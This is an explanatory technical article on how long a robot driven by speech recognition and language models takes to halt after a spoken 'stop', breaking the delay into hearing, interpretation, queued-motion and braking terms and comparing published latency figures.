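# How long a language-model-driven robot takes to halt after a spoken "stop"

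## The stages between the word "stop" and a robot at rest

Time-to-halt is the time from the onset of a spoken stop word until the robot is at rest and stays at rest. Stopping distance is how far the robot, or its moving part, travels in that time. Both have become harder to state since developers began running robots with language models, neural networks that learn from large amounts of text and can turn a request in ordinary words into steps for a machine.

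A car's stopping distance is the distance it travels while the driver reacts plus the distance it travels while braking. A robot's stopping distance has the same two parts, but several pieces of software, often on more than one computer, take the place of the driver's reaction. Each takes time to run while the wheels or arm keep moving.

### From the microphone to the brakes

Suppose a wheeled robot with an arm is carrying a crate down a warehouse aisle when a worker steps out from behind a rack and says "stop".

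The microphone turns the sound into a stream of numbers. It also picks up the robot's motors, its loudspeaker and anyone else nearby, so software usually cleans the signal and checks whether it contains speech. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Voice Agents*, a survey of systems that act on speech, that an error at this stage can change the course of an exchange before recognition begins.

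A speech recogniser then turns the sound into text. Streaming recognisers give partial text while the person is still talking. Others wait for endpointing, the decision that the speaker has finished.

A program has to connect the recognized text to something the robot can do. *Casting Everything to Online API Services?* (2026), a survey of speech recognition in robots, gives the example of someone who leaves the house and tells a home robot to clean up "this mess", which has to be linked to a vacuuming routine. A language model can make this link by taking the text, often along with a list of the robot's skills, and choosing one. For "stop", it also has to distinguish an order to halt from "stop at the next shelf" or a remark to a colleague.

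A policy sits below the language model and maps what the robot observes to the action it takes. In many recent robots this is a vision-language-action (VLA) policy, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write such a policy as π(A_t | o_t). The observation o_t combines the camera images, the instruction and readings from the robot's joints. The output A_t is an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements that the robot plays back, so some movements are usually waiting in a queue. Chunks are standard for arms, but most policies for driving or walking to a place still predict one step at a time, so the warehouse robot's arm may have a longer queue than its wheels.

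The controller is the computer that turns each movement into motor commands at a fixed rate. *FASTER* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how quickly VLA policies react, describes the typical arrangement, in which a policy server computes movements and a robot client executes them, one per control period. If the server is remote, network time adds to the delay.

The last stage is braking. The motors can slow the robot under power, mechanical brakes can clamp the joints or wheels, or both can act in turn. The stop category, a standard classification of stops, determines when the power is cut.

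### Four terms in one sum

Time-to-halt is the sum of four terms:

T_halt = t_hear + t_interpret + t_queue + t_brake

| Term | Begins | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| t_hear | At the first sound of the stop word | When the recogniser or detector outputs the word |
| t_interpret | At that output | When the software issues a decision to stop |
| t_queue | At that decision | When the controller receives a stop signal or, if none comes, the first command that slows the robot |
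| t_brake | At that signal or command | When the robot is at rest and stays at rest |

Each term begins where the previous one ends, so the terms add up to the total time even when the work they cover overlaps. A streaming recogniser starts processing "stop" before the speaker finishes the word, which shortens t_hear. The language model can also start early. Xu and colleagues distinguish the point when speech seems to have ended from the point when a system commits to an interpretation. They note that a system may start reasoning before speech seems to have ended, as long as it can still retract the result.

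The robot keeps playing back queued movements while the recogniser and the language model work, so t_queue covers only the movements left when the decision arrives. If the queue is already empty, t_queue is zero. But many policies compute the next chunk while the current one runs, which refills the queue while the command is still being processed. Any chunk that the policy began computing before the decision still follows the old instruction.

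Designers can remove some of these terms but only shrink others. Using a fixed stop word that needs no interpretation removes t_interpret. Preemption, the cancelling of queued or ongoing motion, removes most of t_queue. Designers can also remove the step that converts sound into text, but t_hear cannot fall to zero as long as the signal is a word, because part of the word must reach the microphone before any program can distinguish it from "step". t_brake depends on mass, speed and braking force, so better software can shorten it only by making the robot move more slowly beforehand.

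Timing ends only when the robot is at rest and stays there, because a brief pause or a spoken reply can come before the robot has halted. Kadam and Parsa describe how a robot stands still at every chunk boundary when its policy computes the next chunk only after the current one has run out. An observer could mistake such a pause for a halt just before the arm moves again. Xu and colleagues treat stopping the speech output and cancelling an action as separate control decisions, so a robot may fall silent, or answer that it is stopping, while its arm is still moving.

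### When the clock starts

The same robot on the same day can have four different stopping times, depending on when the count begins.

The earliest point at which timing could start is when the danger appears. Lu and colleagues measure reaction time from a sudden event to the robot's response, which makes sense for a robot that detects the event with its own cameras. With a spoken stop, starting there would also count the time a person needs to notice the danger, decide to act and begin speaking. That time matters a great deal to anyone in the robot's way, but it varies from person to person, and no change to the robot's software will shorten it.

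Timing can also start at the end of the word. Xiao and Cossovich (2026), in *VoiceGuard*, a voice interface for a robot arm on a wheelchair, measured from the end of the utterance to the arm's last joint motion. This is easy to do and common in speech research, where the question is how long a user waits for an answer. For a moving machine, it leaves out the time taken to say the word, while the arm is still moving. It could in principle even produce a negative delay if a detector fired halfway through a drawn-out "stop".

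Robot manufacturers start timing even later, when the controller receives a stop signal. Their "stopping time" is t_brake alone, which is sound for comparing brakes but excludes the delay that speech and language models add.

Time-to-halt is measured from the onset of the word "stop". The robot has no evidence of the command before then, so better design could reduce any of the delay that follows, and anyone with an audio recording can find the onset. Figures measured from another point need converting before they are added to the total. If a figure is measured from the end of the word, the word's duration has to be added. Xu and colleagues warn more generally that microphone-to-action and endpoint-to-response latencies cover different intervals and should not be compared directly.

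### From seconds to metres

If the robot holds a steady speed v until braking begins and then slows at a constant rate a, the stopping distance is

d = v·t_delay + v²/(2a)

Here t_delay is the time before braking begins. It is the sum of t_hear, t_interpret and t_queue, plus any brief lag between when the controller receives the signal and when the robot starts to slow. The first term of the formula is the distance the robot travels during that delay, which is speed times time. The second is the distance it travels while braking, since it takes v/a seconds to stop and averages half of v over that time.

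A robot moving at v = 1 m/s and braking at a = 2 m/s² (values chosen for easy arithmetic) takes half a second to brake and travels v²/(2a) = 0.25 m in that time. Each second of delay before braking adds 1 m. The robot therefore travels 1.25 m in total with a one-second delay and 2.25 m with a two-second delay, when braking accounts for only a ninth of the distance. The delay and the braking add equal distances when the delay is v/(2a), here 0.25 s. With a longer delay, most of the distance comes from the delay, and stronger brakes can save at most 0.25 m.

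If the same robot moves twice as fast, at 2 m/s, it needs four times the distance to brake (1 m) and travels twice as far during each second of delay (2 m).

The formula is an approximation for an arm, because an arm speeds up and slows down along its path. The v in the first part is then the average speed during the delay, and the v in the second is the speed when braking begins. If "stop" comes just as the arm starts a fast reach, the arm can therefore travel farther than the formula would predict from its speed at that instant.

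### Three routes for the same word

How many of the four terms a robot pays in full depends mostly on what the stop has to pass through.

*Reducing Latency in LLM-Based Natural Language Commands Processing for Robot Navigation* (2025) describes a chain of speech recogniser, language model and robot skills. Google's speech recogniser transcribes a spoken command, and one of OpenAI's GPT models turns the text into movements for a mobile robot. If "stop" goes through the same stages as "turn left", each stage delays it, and a mistake at one stage carries over to the next. Because the stages exchange text and commands, an engineer can timestamp each handover and measure the four terms separately.

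A spoken "stop" can also bypass some stages of the chain. *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025) describes a robot arm whose recogniser transcribes continuously. Ordinary commands go to the planner only once the speaker ends with "execute", but "stop" needs no such ending and halts the arm until someone says "okay". This removes the planner's delay but not the recogniser's.

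**A VLA policy that receives the instruction itself.** Here "stop" replaces the policy's current instruction, such as "put the crate on the shelf", and the policy has to respond with movements that bring the robot to rest. There is no separate planner to wait for, but there is usually still a recogniser because, as *Late Breaking Results* (2026) notes, VLA models take typed text. Its own model, Speech-π0.5, feeds encoded speech directly to the policy without a transcript. The new instruction can only take effect when the policy next computes a chunk. *VITA-E* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) criticises earlier interactive systems because many of them have to finish the current action or computing cycle before they can process anything new.

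Liu and colleagues' humanoid robot runs two copies of the model. One carries out the task while the other stands by for speech. When the user says "stop", the standby copy generates a special halt token, which interrupts the active copy and sends a halt command to the robot. This cuts the queue short, though a large model still has to process the word first. Before fine-tuning, the model failed every emergency-stop instruction in the test, so there was no time-to-halt to measure. Liu and colleagues call the stop instantaneous and report how often it worked, but not how long it took. Product news has the same gap. Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, showed a humanoid under a single unified model that stopped adjusting a bed when a user told it to. Infobae's *Crean robots que piensan y actúan para ayudar a personas* (2026) reports that it stopped "immediately" but gives no figure.

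In Xiao and Cossovich's wheelchair robot arm, a small detector on the local computer monitors the microphone at all times and sends "stop" straight to the arm's controller, without using the network or a language model. A request such as bringing a cup to the user's mouth takes a longer route. A wake phrase opens a connection to a language model in the cloud, the model returns a structured request, and a rule-based program runs five checks on it before a VLA policy starts to produce movements. The arm works close to the user's body, and the user often cannot push it away, which is a strong reason to keep the stop independent of an internet connection.

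Such a detector is still software that depends on a microphone and a recognisable word, unlike an emergency stop, which is a safety function triggered by hand that overrides all others until a person resets it. A fast route to the controller also does not guarantee that the robot stays at rest, because a policy that still holds the old instruction can keep producing movement commands. The controller has to reject those commands, or something upstream has to stop sending them. In the wheelchair system, one of the five checks rejects any new task while an interruption is active.

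## Speaking and recognising the word

Time-to-halt is measured from the first sound of "stop", so it excludes the time the person in the robot's way takes to start speaking.

*Mu rhythm motor–auditory delay in imagined speech mirrors overt speech timing*, a study of brain activity during speech, measured how long people take to start speaking under easy conditions. Participants waited for a visual signal and then said "pa", "ta" or "ka". The median delay from signal to sound was 412 ms, and the interquartile range (the span of the middle half) was only 74 ms. A worker who steps out from behind a rack must first notice the robot and judge that it will not stop by itself, so 0.4 s is closer to a minimum than to a typical value.

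Speaking probably takes a little longer to start than pressing a button. *The effects of impulsivity and proactive inhibition on reactive inhibition* compared the two and found slower vocal responses, as several earlier studies had. In *Visual and Verbal Processes in Right-Left Confusion*, however, people were slower to say "right" and "up" than to respond by hand, but not "left" or "down", and the overall difference fell just short of statistical significance. Some of the measured delay may also come from the instrument. *Associations Between Physical Stimulus Size and Vertical Response Locations* describes a common one, a voice key, which registers a response once its loudness passes a preset threshold. "Stop" begins with a quiet hiss, so a voice key, or a robot that detects speech by loudness, would register it slightly late.

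### How long the word lasts

*OpenZilo* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides an indirect estimate of how long it takes to say a stop command. Ten laboratory members wore a ring with a built-in microphone and gave Mandarin commands to a wheeled four-legged robot. Whisper Base, a small speech recogniser from OpenAI, transcribed the commands on a local computer. In one experiment, the median time from the end of the spoken stop command to a verified standstill was 1.32 s. In another, which measured from the cue to stop the robot, the median was 2.18 s.

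The 0.86 s gap covers the person's reaction and the word itself. Subtracting the 0.41 s laboratory reaction time leaves about 0.45 s for the word. This estimate is rough because the two medians come from only partly overlapping sets of trials and the language is not English. The examples below assume 0.4 s for "stop".

Participants also stopped the same robot by briefly moving the ring upward. The robot came to a standstill a median of 0.49 s after the gesture ended. That time includes passing on the command and braking, so most of the extra 0.83 s that speech took must come from capturing and recognising the word.

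### Buffers, speech detectors and silence timers

For a recogniser that waits until the speaker has finished, the first term of the time-to-halt sum breaks down further:

t_hear = t_word + t_buffer + t_silence + t_decode

The first delay is **audio buffering**. A microphone measures sound thousands of times a second, but software passes on the measurements in blocks, and each block has to fill before it can be processed. *Evaluating Strategies for Multimodal Bidirectional Interactions between Pedestrians and AVs* (Clérigo, Schrapel and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets pedestrians speak to a self-driving vehicle through an augmented-reality headset. Retrieving the headset's microphone stream took about 166 ms, whether over a cable or Wi-Fi.

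Larger blocks of audio add more delay. The robot arm in *Learning to Assemble the Soma Cube with Legal-Action Masked DQN* (2025), which assembles a wooden puzzle, has a spoken emergency stop and sends its audio to OpenAI's Whisper service in one-second blocks. If the blocks don't overlap, the end of a word waits half a second on average, and nearly a full second at worst, before the robot sends it. A 0.4 s word also has a 40% chance of being split between two blocks.

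**Voice activity detection** labels each short slice of audio as speech or not speech. The puzzle robot compares loudness with a fixed threshold of −40 dB, while other systems use a small neural network. On a noisy robot, a loudness threshold that is too high can cut off the quiet start of "stop", and one that is too low can let motor hum count as speech, so that the detector never registers the end of the word.

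**Endpointing** usually relies on a timer that starts when the voice stops, resets if the speaker goes on, and marks the utterance as complete when it runs out. Long instructions contain pauses, so the timer has to outlast them. *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* (2026) found that the median pause within a speaker's turn lasted 0.50 s in the Turkish speech it examined, but a fixed timer had to run for 1.38 s to cut in on no more than 10% of pauses.

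Because "stop" is a single word, no further speech resets the end-of-speech timer, and the recogniser delivers the word only after the full wait. *Oído* (2026), a recogniser for a five-dollar microcontroller, waits 0.8 s after speech ends, which is about a fifth of the length of a 3.7 s command but twice the length of "stop".

Repeating the word can lengthen the delay. If someone shouts "stop, stop, stop" with gaps shorter than 0.8 s, each repetition resets the timer, and a recogniser that transcribes only complete utterances will produce no text until the shouting ends.

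Semantic endpointing tries to shorten the wait by considering what the person has said as well as the silence. The gain can be small. In the Turkish study, a language model trained for the purpose saved just under 0.1 s at the same 10% rate of interruptions. Other detectors are faster but still need some audio after the word. In *SoulX-Duplug* (2026), audio arrives in 160 ms chunks, and the model can detect the end of speech only once it has the next chunk. If the word is equally likely to end anywhere in a chunk, the average wait is 80 ms for the rest of that chunk plus 160 ms for the next, or 240 ms. In *Less can be More* (2026), the detector's output must stay above a threshold for eight frames in a row, or 320 ms, before its decision counts. *Next-Turn* (2026) calls 320 ms a standard low-latency target.

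*Phoenix-VAD* (2025) reports a much larger improvement, an 86% reduction from 3,284 ms to 460 ms, but only the first figure includes three seconds of speech. Processing time alone fell from 284 ms in the older design to 140 ms in the new one, a useful saving of about 51%.

### Batch and streaming recognisers

Decoding turns the sound into text. A batch recogniser transcribes a complete recording in one go. Whisper works this way, and *Flavors of Moonshine* (2025) explains that it pads every input to 30 seconds. This makes it inefficient for short commands. For a 0.4 s "stop", almost 99% of what the model processes is padding.

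*Adapting Whisper for Lightweight and Efficient Automatic Speech Recognition of Children* (2025) shows the effect on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. The smallest Whisper model needed nearly as much arithmetic for a 9-second recording as for a 30-second one. It transcribed the 9-second recording faster than real time, at 0.39 times its length, but that still took about 3.5 s. The much larger Whisper Small took about 17 s, or 1.88 times the recording's length.

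Speeds quoted per second of audio can therefore be misleading. The survey *Spatial Speech Perception Systems* (2026) lists 536 ms per second of audio for Whisper Small on an ordinary processor, which would suggest about 0.2 s for "stop". In *Moonshine v2*, Kudlur, King and colleagues (2026) measured 1.94 s for the same model in live use on a MacBook. The hardware and software differ, but the padding accounts for at least part of the gap.

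A streaming recogniser processes speech as it arrives, so it has little left to do after the last sound. Kudlur and colleagues' Moonshine v2 divides speech into 20 ms frames and relates each frame only to the 16 before it and, in some layers of the network, the 4 after it, which cover 80 ms. Because several layers use later frames, the final version of a frame can need up to 320 ms of later audio, though the recogniser can produce provisional text before then.

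Streaming only partly explains why Moonshine v2 is fast. The original Moonshine models process the whole utterance at once, without padding it, and returned text in 27 and 44 ms in the same test. The smallest streaming version took 50 ms. For short commands, using a small model and avoiding padding seem to matter more than streaming. Streaming helps mainly when "stop" comes in the middle of other speech, or when the program can act on the word without waiting for silence.

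Batch models can also imitate streaming by repeatedly transcribing overlapping stretches of audio. *WhisperPipe* (2026) compares a simple version of this method with one that avoids much of the repeated work. Many such systems produce both provisional text, which may change, and confirmed text, which is final. *WhisperKit* (2025) timed both kinds of text for a recogniser on the user's device and for several cloud services. *Fairness Evaluation of Edge-AI Implementation for Cleft Lip and Palate Speech ASR* (2026) ran Whisper Small on a small local computer.

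| Source | Recogniser and location | What the clock covers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kudlur and colleagues | Moonshine v2, three sizes, on a laptop | Detected end of speech to text | 50, 148 and 258 ms |
| Kudlur and colleagues | Whisper Tiny, Base, Small and Large v3, on a laptop | Detected end of speech to text | 0.29, 0.55, 1.94 and 11.29 s |
| *Fairness Evaluation of Edge-AI Implementation for Cleft Lip and Palate Speech ASR* | Whisper Small, on a small local computer | Processing of one short utterance | 363 ms on average |
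| *WhisperPipe* | Whisper adapted for streaming | Last audio frame to confirmed text | 229 ms, against 1,213 ms for simple overlapping |
| *WhisperKit* | Device and fastest cloud service | Delay per word, provisional text | About 0.45 s for both |
| *WhisperKit* | Device and cloud services | Delay per word, confirmed text | About 1.7 s for all |
| Clérigo and colleagues | Whisper Base, local | Speech to recognised intent | 366 ms |
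| Clérigo and colleagues | Whisper Turbo, on a nearby server over 5G | Speech to recognised intent | 440 ms |

The rows time different intervals, so they cannot be ranked. The laptop figures, for instance, start only after a detector has decided that speech has ended, so they exclude any wait for silence. With a 0.4 s word, a 0.8 s silence timer and Whisper Base, t_hear is 0.4 + 0.8 + 0.55 = 1.75 s, excluding buffering. Replacing Whisper Base with the smallest Moonshine v2 reduces t_hear to 1.25 s. Keeping Whisper Base and removing the timer instead reduces it to 0.95 s. At 1 m/s, the robot would travel 1.75, 1.25 and 0.95 m in these times, before it begins to interpret the command.

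Acting on provisional text is the simplest way to avoid the wait. In the WhisperKit comparison, it would save about 1.25 s per word. If the provisional text is wrong, for example because "stop" becomes "stopwatch", the robot has only paused unnecessarily. Acting early is much riskier for "lift" or "forward", because a mistake could make the robot move.

Whether the recogniser runs on the robot or elsewhere makes little difference to these averages. WhisperKit on a device and the fastest cloud service gave provisional text equally quickly. In Clérigo and colleagues' test the remote route was 74 ms slower, but it also used a larger and more accurate model. Predictability is a stronger reason to use a local recogniser. *Casting Everything to Online API Services?* describes onboard latency as low and predictable and cloud latency as dependent on the network, and recommends onboard recognition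 for time-critical commands. However, a local model has to be in memory already, since loading Whisper Small took almost 3 s in the cleft-speech study.

### Noise, distance and who is speaking

Sound covers ten metres in about 30 ms, so distance itself adds little delay. It mainly makes the voice fainter. In open space a voice loses about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, while the motor noise reaching the robot's microphones stays the same. *Spatial Speech Perception Systems* reports that one small Whisper model works at speech-to-noise ratios above about −5 dB, where the noise has about three times the power of the voice. Software that isolates the speaker can extend this to about −10 dB, but it adds a processing step before recognition.

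The design of some robots can make spoken commands harder to recognise. NAO, a small humanoid, has its microphones near its cooling fans, and rotor noise makes the problem worse on drones. In *Normalise or condition?* (2026), a study of spoken commands under rotor noise, the system accepts a command only when two successive 100 ms windows agree. The neural network needs about 3 ms per window on the drone's computer, so nearly all of the 200 ms delay comes from this rule, which guards against errors.

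The robot's own voice is another source of noise. Its loudspeaker sits close to its microphones, so software has to subtract the robot's speech from what they pick up. Xu and colleagues note that any speech left over can cause false interruptions, which adaptive detectors are designed to prevent. But a detector that becomes less sensitive whenever the robot speaks is also more likely to miss a person who says "stop" at that moment.

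Frightened people sound different from the recordings developers use to test speech recognisers. Clérigo and colleagues generated their test commands with a speech synthesiser and acknowledge that these leave out accents, hesitation, wind and overlapping speakers. LibriSpeech, a standard benchmark, consists of audiobook readings. A shout has a higher pitch and a longer vowel than read speech, so good results on such recordings are a weak guide to how well a recogniser will handle an alarmed "stop". Unclear speech can also slow a recogniser down. In the cleft-speech study, Whisper occasionally got stuck repeating its own output, which lengthened processing.

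Some systems add an attention gate, which discards speech that does not seem to be meant for the machine. The simplest gate is a wake word, such as "car" in Clérigo and colleagues' command "Car, stop". The person has to say this extra word first, and the system ignores the command if it misses the word. Their best detector missed "car" in 3.2% of commands, even with clean synthetic speech. Other gates estimate from the sound and the conversation whom the speaker is addressing. Such a gate is most likely to exclude a bystander who has never spoken to the robot, who may also be the person most in need of stopping it. Exempting "stop" from the gate solves this, but the robot will then sometimes halt when one worker says "stop" to another.

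### The cost of a missed word

If the recogniser misses "stop", the person has to say it again. Suppose that it misses 5% of attempts and that the person repeats the word one second after first saying it. If each miss is independent of the last, the average added delay is

0.05 × 1 s + 0.05² × 1 s + 0.05³ × 1 s + … ≈ 0.053 s

The added delay averages only 53 ms because 95% of commands have none. The other 5% are delayed by a second or more.

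Assuming that misses are independent is also optimistic, because whatever made the recogniser miss the first "stop", such as a loud motor or an unfamiliar accent, is usually still there a second later. The right-hand column shows the results if the recogniser misses half of all repeats.

| | Misses are independent | Half of all repeats also fail |
|---|---|---|
| No added delay | 95% | 95% |
| 1 s added | 4.75% | 2.5% |
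| 2 s or more added | 0.25% | 2.5% |
| Average added delay | 0.05 s | 0.10 s |
| Delay that 99% of commands stay within | 1 s | 3 s |

A 5% failure rate is realistic for a spoken "stop". In Ding and colleagues' two experiments, it failed to halt the robot in 2 of 50 trials and in 3 of 50. Their median times cover only the successful trials. *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* reports that its robot arm detected "stop" in every trial, but with only three participants.

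The assumption that a person repeats the command after one second may also be optimistic. When everything worked, Ding and colleagues' robot typically came to rest 1.32 s after the end of the word, so a person who waits to see whether the command has succeeded will often take longer than a second to try again.

Missed words also complicate the choice between a fast recogniser and an accurate one. Clérigo and colleagues' local model got 7.0% of words wrong and the remote one 2.9%. If each model missed "stop" at those rates and every miss added a second, recognition would take an average of 0.44 s locally and 0.47 s remotely. The local model would still be slightly faster on average, but the speaker would have to repeat the word more than twice as often.

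Designers can lower the miss rate by accepting less certain matches. The puzzle-assembling arm instead requires a confidence above 0.9 for every command, including "stop". A high threshold makes sense for "start", where a false accept sets the arm moving. The threshold for "stop" should be lower, because a false accept usually just pauses the arm, while a false reject may cause an injury.

### Models that listen while they talk

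People may also need to interrupt a robot while it is speaking. Full-duplex speech models allow this because they listen and talk at the same time. Researchers have begun to measure how quickly these models stop talking when interrupted, but the experiments don't measure how quickly a robot stops moving.

In *DuplexAct*, Dong, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested ten such models, using a control program to play a recorded interruption while each model was speaking. A model passed the Stop test if it ended its current turn before the session finished, even after the interruption was over. All ten passed in at least 94% of trials. The models differed far more in yield latency, the time from the start of the interruption to the end of the model's turn, which ranged from 0.96 s for Moshi to 5.20 s for Raon-SpeechChat. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2.1 took 1.61 s. At five seconds, it is hard to tell whether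 a model stopped because of the interruption or had finished what it was going to say.

The interruptions were also full remarks, such as a comment about needing a microphone, so the latencies may not apply to a single sharp "stop". Moshi was the fastest to stop, but in about 29% of the trials in which it stopped, it began talking again while the user was still speaking. GPT-Realtime-2.1 stopped every time, but it also often stopped when it should have continued. In a separate test with background voices, remarks to other people and brief responses such as "uh-huh", it kept talking only 57% of the time.

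Casanova, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *VoiceChat-TTS*, measured a smaller part of the process. Their model turns text into speech and has learned to fall silent when it receives a special interruption token. In 200 test conversations, its speech stopped on average 228.3 ms after the interruption began. When the software also forced a frame of silence into the output, the average fell to 89.9 ms, close to the 80 ms length of one frame of the model's audio. The share of cases in which speech ended within 320 ms rose from 96.8% to 100%.

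These times exclude voice detection. The researchers located the start of the interrupting speech in the recordings and inserted the token at that point. A live system would first have to detect the voice. To match these times, it would have to react to any voice, whatever the word, because the first few milliseconds of "stop" sound much like those of "sorry".

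## Interpreting the command with a language model

If a robot sends everything it hears to a language model, it keeps moving after the recogniser outputs "stop" until the model answers and a program turns the answer into a command. This delay is t_interpret, the second term of the time-to-halt sum, and it has five parts:

t_interpret = t_wait + t_network + t_prompt + n·t_token + t_parse

The request may first have to wait for the model to finish earlier work (t_wait). If the model runs on another computer, data must travel there and back (t_network). The model then processes its input, the prompt (t_prompt), and produces an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token takes t_token, and n is the number of tokens the program needs before it can act. The program then takes t_parse to turn those tokens into a robot command.

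Designers have the most control over n, the number of tokens the model generates before the program can act. It is 1 if the first token is enough, and several hundred if the program has to wait for a paragraph of reasoning.

### Processing the prompt and producing the answer

The word "stop" is a small part of the model's input, which usually also includes standing instructions, a list of skills, some history and one or more camera images. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) calculates delays for a robot whose three camera images become 768 tokens and whose spoken or written instruction takes up 32.

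A model can process the tokens of a prompt in parallel, but it generates its answer one token at a time because each new token depends on the ones before it. The computer has to read the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) from memory for every new token, so memory speed usually limits how fast the model can answer.

*LocalNav* (Baumann, Boyle and colleagues, 2026) measured the speed of a 4-billion-parameter model on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer made for robots. The model chooses where a robot should look next for an object in a home. It processed prompts at 1,271 tokens per second but produced answers at 18 tokens per second. With an average prompt of 2,747 tokens and an average answer of 487, it spent about 2.2 s on the prompt and 27 s on the answer.

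The team then trained the model to give shorter answers and stored its parameters with fewer bits, which more than doubled how fast it produced tokens. A query now took about 7 s, and the robot found its target in 34.5% of searches, down slightly from 35.2%. Neither change shortened the roughly 2 s the model needed to process the prompt.

A shorter prompt takes less time to process. At 1,271 tokens per second, 100 tokens take 0.08 s, although short prompts use the hardware less efficiently. A request that asks only whether someone has ordered the robot to halt can leave out most of the history and often the images too. Long histories are especially slow to process. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a VLA policy with 2.7 billion parameters takes 53 ms on a Jetson Thor, a newer robot computer, with only the current images. It takes 123 ms with images from 100 earlier steps and 768 ms with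 images from 1,000.

Real systems take longer than such calculations predict, because the calculations assume that the hardware always runs at full speed. *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) reports a theoretical minimum of 108 ms and a measured median of 225 ms for one policy on a powerful desktop graphics card. A single pass through the vision-language model took 183 ms of the measured time. On the rover's own computer, a Jetson Thor, the theoretical minimum was 340 ms. If the real time is also about twice the minimum, it would be roughly 0.7 s.

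### Acting on the first token

Very small models can take longer to process the prompt than to generate the answer. In *LiteVLA-H*, Williams, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested a drone policy with 256 million parameters on a Jetson AGX Orin. Processing the prompt took 48 ms, and each further token added about 1.4 ms. The first action token arrived after 51 ms, a one-sentence description of the scene after 150 ms and three sentences after 165 ms. The 99 ms between the first token and the single sentence would be enough for about 70 tokens, far more than most sentences contain, so writing a sentence must involve some further delay.

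Acting on the first token would save about 0.1 s for this drone and 27 s for Baumann and colleagues' original model. Two other studies fall between these extremes. *Seeing at the Edge* (2026) timed an image question-answering model on two inexpensive boards. *DynaHMRC* (2026), a study of robots that plan together, timed another model with 4 billion parameters.

| Source | Model and computer | First token | Whole answer |
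|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | 256 million parameters, Jetson AGX Orin | 0.05 s | 0.15–0.16 s |
| *Seeing at the Edge* | Image model, Jetson Orin Nano | 0.7 s | 5.6 s |
| *Seeing at the Edge* | Image model, Raspberry Pi processor | 2.7 s | 22.8 s |
| Baumann and colleagues | 4 billion parameters, Jetson AGX Orin, original | About 2.2 s | About 29 s |
| Baumann and colleagues | The same, after shortening and compression | About 2.2 s | About 7 s |
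| *DynaHMRC* | 4 billion parameters, Jetson AGX Orin | Not given | 12.4 s on average, 20.1 s at most |
| *DynaHMRC* | 4 billion parameters, desktop graphics card | Not given | 4.2 s on average |
| Baumann and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro, in the cloud | Not given | 9.5 s median, 10.9 s on average |

The first-token times for Baumann and colleagues' own model come from dividing the prompt length by the processing speed and adding the time to generate one output token. At 1 m/s, the warehouse robot would travel 5 cm before the smallest model produced its first token, 2.2 m before the 4-billion-parameter model did, and 9.5 m during a typical cloud query.

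Programs often have good reason to wait for the language model's whole answer. In Xiao and Cossovich's wheelchair arm, for example, the program cannot check whether the object and destination are clear until the model has filled in all six fields of its structured request. A stop command has no object or destination, so the model can express it in a single token.

That token should have no other use. A program that halted whenever an answer began with the ordinary word "stop" would also halt on the answer "Stop at shelf 4, then turn left". Developers can add a special token to the model's vocabulary and train the model to produce it only for a halt. Recognising this token takes almost no time, because the program only has to compare two numbers.

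Acting on the first token does not help if the model writes out its reasoning before it names an action. Baumann and colleagues found that suppressing the reasoning made their robot much worse at finding objects. A developer could keep the reasoning for navigation and train the model to skip it for "stop". Cloud services may hide the reasoning from the user, so the length of the visible answer can be a poor guide to the wait. Gemini's answers in the same study averaged 206 visible tokens, a count that excludes its reasoning.

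### Waiting behind an earlier request

The delays given so far are for a model that is free when "stop" arrives. A robot's model may instead be planning the next step or describing the scene, and many programs send it one request at a time, so "stop" may have to wait.

If every request took the same time L and "stop" arrived at a random moment during one of them, the average wait would be L/2. When the lengths vary, the wait is longer, because a random moment is more likely to fall within a long request than a short one. For requests with average length L and standard deviation σ, the average wait is

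t_wait = (L/2)·(1 + σ²/L²)

Baumann and colleagues' cloud queries averaged 10.86 s with a standard deviation of 5.74 s. If a robot sent such queries back to back and never cancelled one, "stop" would wait an average of 6.9 s before the model received it. Processing "stop" would then take as long as any other query, unless the developers had built a faster way to handle it.

Cancelling the earlier request removes most of this wait. A model that produces 18 tokens per second can stop generating at the next token, within about 56 ms, although interrupting it while it processes a prompt may take longer.

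Williams and colleagues prioritize requests instead. Their drone requests an action about 20 times a second and a scene description at most once every three action requests. Action requests start immediately, while the software delays or skips a description if an action is due. The same rule would suit "stop", but it only determines which request starts next. If a 150 ms description is already under way and the software cannot interrupt it, "stop" still waits 75 ms on average.

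Keeping a second copy of the model free for new speech avoids the queue but takes more memory and computing power, which are scarce on a mobile robot.

### Network delays and slow cloud replies

A remote computer can be so much faster than the robot's own that it makes up for the round-trip network delay. Jiang and colleagues calculate the total delay for the same 2.7-billion-parameter policy on a data-centre chip, which needs only 3 ms to compute the movements.

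| Where the policy runs | Calculated delay |
|---|---|
| On the robot (Jetson Thor) | 53 ms |
| Nearby server over Wi-Fi 7 | 8 ms |
| Nearby server over 5G | 28 ms |
| Nearby server over 4G | 73 ms |
| Distant cloud server over 4G | 273 ms |

Uploading the camera images accounts for about 20 ms of the 4G delay. A request containing only the word "stop" would avoid nearly all of that upload time, but not the 50 ms of the signal's round trip.

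A robot can receive answers frequently even when each one arrives late. Over a 4G connection to a distant server, sending new images before receiving the previous answer raises the calculated rate from about 4 answers per second to 50, but each answer still arrives 273 ms after the robot took the images. A policy that "runs at 50 Hz" may therefore take more than a quarter of a second to respond to a new instruction.

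These calculations also assume that the network delay never changes. In practice it varies from one message to the next, which engineers call jitter, and a lost message has to be sent again. If the warehouse robot drives behind a metal rack and loses its connection, the delay has no upper limit. Many robots therefore have a watchdog timer, which halts the robot if no message arrives from the server for a set time. With a limit of 0.5 s, a broken connection can delay braking by at most about half a second, but a shorter limit makes the robot halt more often for harmless gaps in the network.

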